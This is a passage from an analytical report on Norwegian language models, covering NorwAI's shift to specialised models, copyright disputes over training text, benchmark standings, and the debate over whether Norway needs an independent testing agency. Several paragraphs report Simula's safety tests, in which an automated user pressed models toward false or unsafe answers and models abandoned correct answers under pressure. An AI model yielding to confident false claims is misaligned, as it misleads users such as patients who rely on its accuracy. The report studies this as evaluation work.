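| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone provided nearly all the benefit. This supports NorwAI's close ties with Schibsted and NRK, and gave newspaper publishers a good argument for payment. The results were bad for novelists, but the tests mostly measured skills such as factual knowledge, translation and reading comprehension. Fiction did make the models' writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing before anyone draws conclusions about what novels contribute.

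Some of the gain from newspapers may come from longer training rather than from the newspapers themselves. The models in the last four rows received 10,000 more rounds of training than the base model, and no model received the same extra training on ordinary text. The comparison between newspapers and fiction is more reliable because both had the same number of extra rounds.

The most important result for NorwAI is that adding the copyrighted text made very little difference to the models that started from Mistral, which were generally better than the ones trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on instructions narrowed the gap further. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more brought diminishing returns, or its training text already contained similar material. They could not tell which, because Mistral has not disclosed what it used.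 Since NorwAI now starts from foreign models, its partners' newspapers may be worth less to it than they would have been in 2023. However, the experiment covered only one model size and one foreign model, so it does not settle the matter.

Copyright has also been a problem in NorwAI's own collections. Gulla wrote in April 2025 that some of the training text in the published models was "not as free from copyrighted content as we had hoped". He planned a new general model with a clean collection and more text from media houses. The centre released Magistral-24B later that year, after replacing its library material with an updated selection with suitable licences. Gulla and colleagues say the share of copyrighted material has fallen substantially over the three collections, but more than half of the newest one still comes from the web, where most text is under copyright even if it carries no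 notice.

The Mímir partners had meant to release the base models, but after hearing the results, some rights holders wanted to reinterpret the agreements that covered part of the training text. The partners removed about a billion words of newspaper text, then trained and released new models, which performed about as well as the originals.

The government chose to pay, and the library's August 2026 models were the first trained on copyrighted Norwegian newspapers in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no. Aas and Larsen report in *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene* (2026) that the AI expert Morten Goodwin thinks these models can make a difference. The arrangement may not be secure. Two months later, the rights holders' organisation Kopinor asked culture minister Lubna Jaffery in *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) how the government could abruptly stop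 its most important AI project for Norwegian language and society.

### Standings in 2026

Foreign open-weight models have improved quickly, and the small ones now do well in Norwegian without any help from Norway. LTG's *normistral-11b-thinking-gguf*, the download page for a newer version of NorMistral-11B, includes a preliminary comparison with foreign models of similar size. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 each beat the Norwegian model on eight of twelve measures. On commonsense reasoning questions in Bokmål, NorMistral answered 70.7% correctly, compared with 81.9% for Gemma and 83.8% for Qwen. Gemma and Qwen were also far ahead at rewriting and summarising, but another AI model judged those tasks and may have missed clumsy Norwegian.

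NorMistral kept its lead in Nynorsk quiz questions and in Norwegian idioms, where it scored 55.7% in Bokmål against 43.7% for Gemma and 22.1% for Qwen. It was also slightly better at telling positive from negative reviews. The older NorEval results show much the same pattern. Norwegian training helps most with the language itself and with things that only Norwegians are likely to know.

The National Library of Norway (2026) found something similar in May when it compared its Borealis models with others. The Borealis models were strongest in Norwegian language and knowledge, but Gemma, the model they were based on, remained strong on several general measures. At that point, the library had used newspaper text only to create 10,000 fine-tuning tasks. These slightly improved results on some measures, and the library expected larger improvements only from pretraining.

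Good scores on such tests do not show that a model is safe to use. For Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026), researchers tested 21 models in Norwegian situations, with an automated user that kept pressing for a wrong or unsafe answer. Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher than their Gemma originals on health scenarios, but the two largest Borealis models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who confidently insisted on something false. The researchers suspect that Norwegian fine-tuning made the models more fluent and more accommodating. In Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment*, models that ranked higher on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on safety.

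None of the Norwegian language comparisons above includes the strongest closed models. Those models are much larger than Gemma 3 and Qwen3, so they very probably outperform the Norwegian models on general tasks too. It is less certain that they are also better with Norwegian idioms, and a public test of this would cost little.

Gulla and colleagues recommend NorwAI's newest model, Magistral-24B, for complicated reasoning and long documents, but they give no benchmark scores for it. NorwAI gives none on the model's download page either, and independent results are hard to find. This is a serious gap for a centre that wants hospitals and public agencies to consider its models, especially since the NorEval tests are freely available and 22,000 processor-hours went into the training.

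Use of the models is also difficult to judge. The six models from the summer of 2024 had more than 10,000 downloads by that November, which Gulla took as proof of a need for smaller models. The reasoning version of Magistral had 240 in one month in mid-2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation may download a model many times or download it once and run it for years. The Nordic-only licence probably reduces downloads. It also rules out resale, and approval can take a day or two. Oslo's NorMistral has no such limits in its licence, so it is an easier choice for a company that wants to sell a product based on a Norwegian model.

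## Should Norway build specialised models, test foreign ones, or both?

In 2023 and 2024 NorwAI aimed to build larger general models, going from 23 billion parameters to 47 billion. In 2025 Gulla instead wanted others to train most of Norway's general models so that his centre could adapt models to fields such as medicine and construction. In early 2026, two researchers proposed in Dagens Næringsliv that Norway set up an agency to test the models it depends on. Gulla and Thaulow replied that testing was not enough.

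### The turn to specialised models

Gulla's April 2025 plan relied on a division of labour. The National Library, the University of Oslo's language group and NorwAI had worked well together on the Mímir experiment, and they applied for money to set up a national centre for language modelling. Gulla expected the centre to train many of the country's general models, which would free NorwAI to adapt models and find uses for them. In *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, Svein Arne Brygfjeld, the library's AI adviser, adds that the application also covered law, education and the Sámi languages.

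The Research Council (Forskningsrådet) did not fund the centre. Its *50 søknader om å bli nasjonalt senter på kunstig intelligens* (2025) lists a "Norwegian Center for Language Modeling" among the 50 applicants, but the council chose six others, each of which gets up to 200 million kroner over five years. According to the Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*, the six centres work on learning, trustworthy AI, creativity, robots, sustainable AI and decision support. Several of them will almost certainly work with language models, but none has the task Gulla had in mind.

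In September 2025 Gulla told NorwAI that the centre was "slowly moving away from pretraining generic language models". He wanted its research to be more relevant to industry and lead to more innovation, and said that fine-tuned models cost less to train, need less data and can be small enough to run locally. He also said early experiments with Schibsted suggested that they could compete with much larger international models. The shortage of Norwegian text, which had held back the centre's largest from-scratch model, is another good reason for the change, though he did not mention it then.

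Gulla planned to adapt a model to a field by continual pretraining on the field's texts, followed by fine-tuning on examples of particular jobs. Specialists have to help collect the material and judge the results. In construction, NorwAI gathers examples with Bedre Megaprosjekter ("Better Megaprojects"), a national programme for the country's largest and most complex projects. Building laws and standards differ between countries, so a general model can easily give an answer that is correct for another country but wrong for Norway. Gulla hoped to develop a method that the centre could reuse in other fields. His plans for the ocean industries were vaguer, because the data there is fragmented and hard to collect, and much of it is not text.

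Gulla planned a hosted service with Telenor for the many organisations that might want such a model but cannot run one. Telenor's "AI factory" in Oslo has the necessary computers. A customer's software would send text to a NorwAI model on Telenor's machines and get the answer back. The service was to start with an early version of Magistral in the autumn of 2025 and gradually add more of the centre's models. A small municipality would not have to buy hardware, and its data would stay in Norway. But the service would not help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

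### The exchange in Dagens Næringsliv

Tellef Raabe and Aksel Sterri work at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo. According to Thaulow and Gulla's summary, Raabe and Sterri's article called for a national AI safety agency to test and evaluate the large language models on which Norway increasingly relies. Thaulow and Gulla agree that Norway needs to be able to do this, but object that Raabe and Sterri seem to picture a future with a few large foreign models. Thaulow and Gulla expect many specialised models, with the general ones as "just one component among many". They argue that a general safety agency could not, alone, test a model made to understand Norwegian patient records.

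They also argue that people who test models must also build them, comparing a tester who has never trained a model to a food critic who has never been in a kitchen. The comparison gives their argument little support, since plenty of food critics have never cooked for a living and can still tell when a dish is bad. A tester mostly needs realistic situations and somebody who knows the right answers.

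Simula, for example, tested 21 models with its persistent automated user, in situations that involved the welfare agency NAV, child welfare or the electronic ID system BankID. The researchers ran each test ten times per model, and another language model scored the conversations. Testers need to know Norwegian public services to do this, but they don't need to have trained a language model or have access to the tested model's parameters. The scores only rank models against each other, so the top-ranked model may still be unsafe.

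Builders are more useful when the question is why a model failed. Simula suspects that Norwegian fine-tuning made the two largest Borealis models more accommodating. To check this, somebody would have to train several versions of the same model on different examples and compare them. So Thaulow and Gulla are right that a country with no builders would understand its test results poorly. But that does not mean the builders should do the testing, or that a testing agency has to wait until Norway has more models of its own.

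One reason to separate building models from testing them is that developers who write their own tests are assessing their own work. Thaulow and Gulla write that safety in their hospital models is built in from the start and "not added afterward by an external testing body". Developers should think about safety from the start, but that doesn't make their own tests independent. Simula examined the safety reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish on their models, and concluded that nobody should treat the reports as independent assurance. A university centre has less money at stake than those companies, but it also wants its models to do well.

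### Are specialised models safer?

Thaulow and Gulla give several arguments for their claim that specialised models "offer better safety than generic ones". The weakest is that the training data are known and controllable. NorwAI knows what data it adds, but not what Mistral used to train the model underneath Magistral-24B. Anything that model learned, including errors and unwanted behaviour, may remain after the later training. The argument would work only for a specialised model trained from scratch on selected text.

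They also say that specialised models are smaller and more transparent. But nobody can tell how a model will treat a patient by reading its parameters, whether it has four billion or 24 billion. A smaller model is cheaper to test repeatedly. A hospital can also keep a fixed version of it, but that is true of any open-weight model. Small size does not make a model behave better, either. In Simula's safety evaluation of five models, some of the smaller ones had the most critical failures.

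The best argument for specialised models is that professionals can judge them against clinical, legal or technical standards. A narrow task has clearer right answers than "be a helpful assistant", and a doctor will notice mistakes that a computer scientist misses. But doctors can judge a foreign general model's answers to the same questions in the same way. They would also have to test it over whole conversations. In the hardest medical cases in Simula's tests, where the user confidently asserted something false, 85% to 92% of responses were critical failures, and every model had this weakness. Models often began with a correct answer and then abandoned it, so doctors who checked only first answers would probably have approved some of these models.

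Finally, Thaulow and Gulla point out that specialised models work within Norwegian rules from the start. This may save a good deal of legal work, but a Norwegian hospital has to follow Norwegian law whichever model it buys.

A specialised model can therefore be safer for its own task, mainly because people can define the task and check the answers. But it doesn't make the general assistants that people already use any safer. Simula reports that 67% of Norwegian workers use AI at work and that 61% trust it there. A nurse who has an excellent model for patient records may still ask ChatGPT about a dose. Norway needs somebody to test ChatGPT even if all of Gulla's planned models turn out well, which is the strongest point in Raabe and Sterri's favour.

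### The hospital project

Thaulow and Gulla's main example is a project with Helse Midt-Norge, the health authority for Central Norway, whose IT company, Hemit, serves more than 20,000 users. In October 2025, Hemit, St. Olavs hospital and NorwAI presented a plan to test the hypothesis that smaller Norwegian models, trained and fine-tuned for health, will perform better than large international general ones (*New plans for cooperation in the health domain*). Eric Monteiro, another NTNU professor, leads NorwAI's part of the work. NorwAI still described the comparison as planned when Hemit applied to become a partner in December, and has apparently published no results from it since.

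Two months after that application, Thaulow and Gulla wrote in the newspaper that a general American model "can never replace" such a health model, however many billions of dollars go into it. They stated as fact what the project had been set up to find out. In April 2025 Gulla expected a first fine-tuned health model by that summer, but in September the partners were still assessing which hospital tasks to try. Some of the delay is understandable, because he wanted to be sure of meeting the rules on health data and certification.

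The models differ in size, in Norwegian training and in medical training, so even a clear win for NorwAI's model would be hard to attribute to any one of these. Medical training alone might explain a win over an unmodified foreign model. A fairer comparison would include a foreign open-weight model fine-tuned on the same medical texts, and a large foreign model that can search the hospital's own documents. If either did as well as NorwAI's model, the hospital would need good data and people who can adapt a model, but not necessarily a Norwegian base model.

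Thaulow and Gulla say that OpenAI and Google cannot make these health models because they lack Norwegian health data and knowledge of Norwegian clinical practice. They are probably right about the companies, but a Norwegian institution can adapt the companies' open models itself. The National Library did this with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, in *What is adaptation to Norwegian conditions*, reports that the resulting NB-Whisper transcribes Norwegian speech and dialects far better than earlier technology, although it still sometimes adds things that nobody said. Anyone in the health service can use it for free.

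The directorate also sets out two options for adapting language models to health care in *How to adapt to Norwegian conditions?*, either one fairly large model for the whole sector or several smaller ones for different purposes. Thaulow and Gulla clearly prefer many models, but a single shared one would be easier for an outside body to test. *What is needed to adapt to Norwegian conditions?* lists material including textbooks, medical terminologies and reference works such as Felleskatalogen, a catalogue of medicines. Some of this material requires a licence, so copyright is also a problem for health models. The joint AI plan for the health service, as the directorate describes it in *Initiated*, calls for models that work as well in Nynorsk as in Bokmål, and that function in Sámi if they are to be used in the Sámi administrative area. NorwAI's training text contains little Nynorsk or Sámi.

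In *Adaptation to the Norwegian health and care services*, the directorate also warns against adapting a model to Norwegian conditions alone, because medical knowledge is international. This matters for NorwAI, whose seven-billion-parameter model did well on Norwegian quiz questions but poorly on science. A hospital would not want a model to lose some of its pharmacology knowledge while becoming better at writing Norwegian patient notes.

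### What the state chose

The state pays for both building and testing, and it gave the main responsibility for each to institutions other than NorwAI. In the 2025 budget, Parliament asked the National Library to provide language models for use in Norwegian society. The main sums since then are:

| Purpose | Million kroner | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| The library's organisation and own computing | 20 | 2025 |
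| Computing through Sigma2, which runs the national research supercomputers | 20 | 2025 |
| Newspaper text for training | 45 a year | 2026, and proposed for 2027 |
| KI Norge, the government's AI unit | 45.1, about 30 of it for safety and model evaluation | Proposed for 2027 |

Brygfjeld concedes that the first 40 million kroner is a small sum compared with what the technology giants spend. Each of the six new research centres can get five times that 40 million, but over five years.

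The library used the money to adapt foreign open models, much as Gulla would have done. With the Borealis models of August 2026, it has in effect taken over the job Gulla intended for the national centre. It shares its models on more generous terms than NorwAI does. Digi.no reports that both public bodies and private companies may use them freely. But the library's commission is defined by language, and nobody has received a similar national commission for hospitals, construction or finance. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* repeats Gulla's claim that a model refined for a well-defined field can beat a far larger one there. It also notes that health models need testing before clinicians can use them.

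Paying for newspaper text fits Gulla's wish for copyright-cleared training data and more material from media houses. The library's agreement is with Kopinor, which acts for the publishers' association MBL. MBL announced on 18 November, in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026), that the first 45 million kroner were ready to be paid out. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that journalists at the newspapers concerned can get up to about 10,000 kroner each.

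Book authors have done worse, because the 2027 budget proposal contains no money for the agreement on books that the library and Kopinor have finished negotiating. Kopinor complained about this in October. It argues that books add long, connected reasoning, specialist knowledge and more varied language. Kopinor has an obvious interest in the matter, and newspapers accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the Mímir experiment. Still, a government that wanted specialised models would have a reason to pay for non-fiction, since textbooks are the kind of material the Directorate of Health asks for.

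On testing, the government has moved some way towards Raabe and Sterri's position without creating a separate agency. It set up KI Norge largely to speed up the use of AI. The Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* describes a "sandbox" in which companies can develop and train AI systems safely. The 2027 proposal would also give KI Norge a wider safety mandate. This is slightly awkward because a body that promotes AI would have to tell people when not to use it. Norway also has an independent tester, the Centre for AI Security and Safety, which Simula founded in February 2026, the month of Thaulow and Gulla's reply.

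Lasse Ruud, who has worked in IT for about 30 years, is sceptical of KI Norge. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* (2026), addressed to the new digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, Ruud says it is easier to see what the money will be spent on than what it will improve. Ruud would also be wary of giving anyone the job of deciding what a good model is. Stefano Nichele, a professor at Østfold University College, welcomes the money in *En trygg KI-modell er ikke et trygt samfunn* (2026) but thinks testing only the models is too narrow. Nichele points out that an AI agent combines a model with memory, tools and permission to act, so a model that passes its tests may still do harm once it can spend money or remember false information. This applies to Gulla's specialised models as much as to ChatGPT. A hospital would have to test the whole system, including the documents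 the model can search and what it is allowed to do with a patient's record.

The Language Council would rather share the work of building models with Norway's neighbours. Teigland, its acting director, writes that Norway has too little text and money to build large base models from scratch, and that the best national models so far all build on large international ones. The survey that the digitalisation ministry commissioned in 2025 reached a similar conclusion about the costs and, like Thaulow and Gulla, lists a lack of expertise among the obstacles. Teigland proposes cooperating through New Nordics AI, a Nordic-Baltic centre that the Nordic Council of Ministers set up in 2025 and that now has a network for language models. Sweden and Denmark have their own model projects, but the countries have mostly worked separately.

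Nordic cooperation would suit Gulla's specialised models rather well. NorwAI already trains on Danish and Swedish text. If the Nordic countries jointly built a base model with documented training data, Thaulow and Gulla could truthfully say that they know what their models have learned. Norwegian hospitals and builders could then add their own material. The Nordic countries would still need a lot of English text to make such a model good at medicine or engineering, and somebody would have to pay for the computing.
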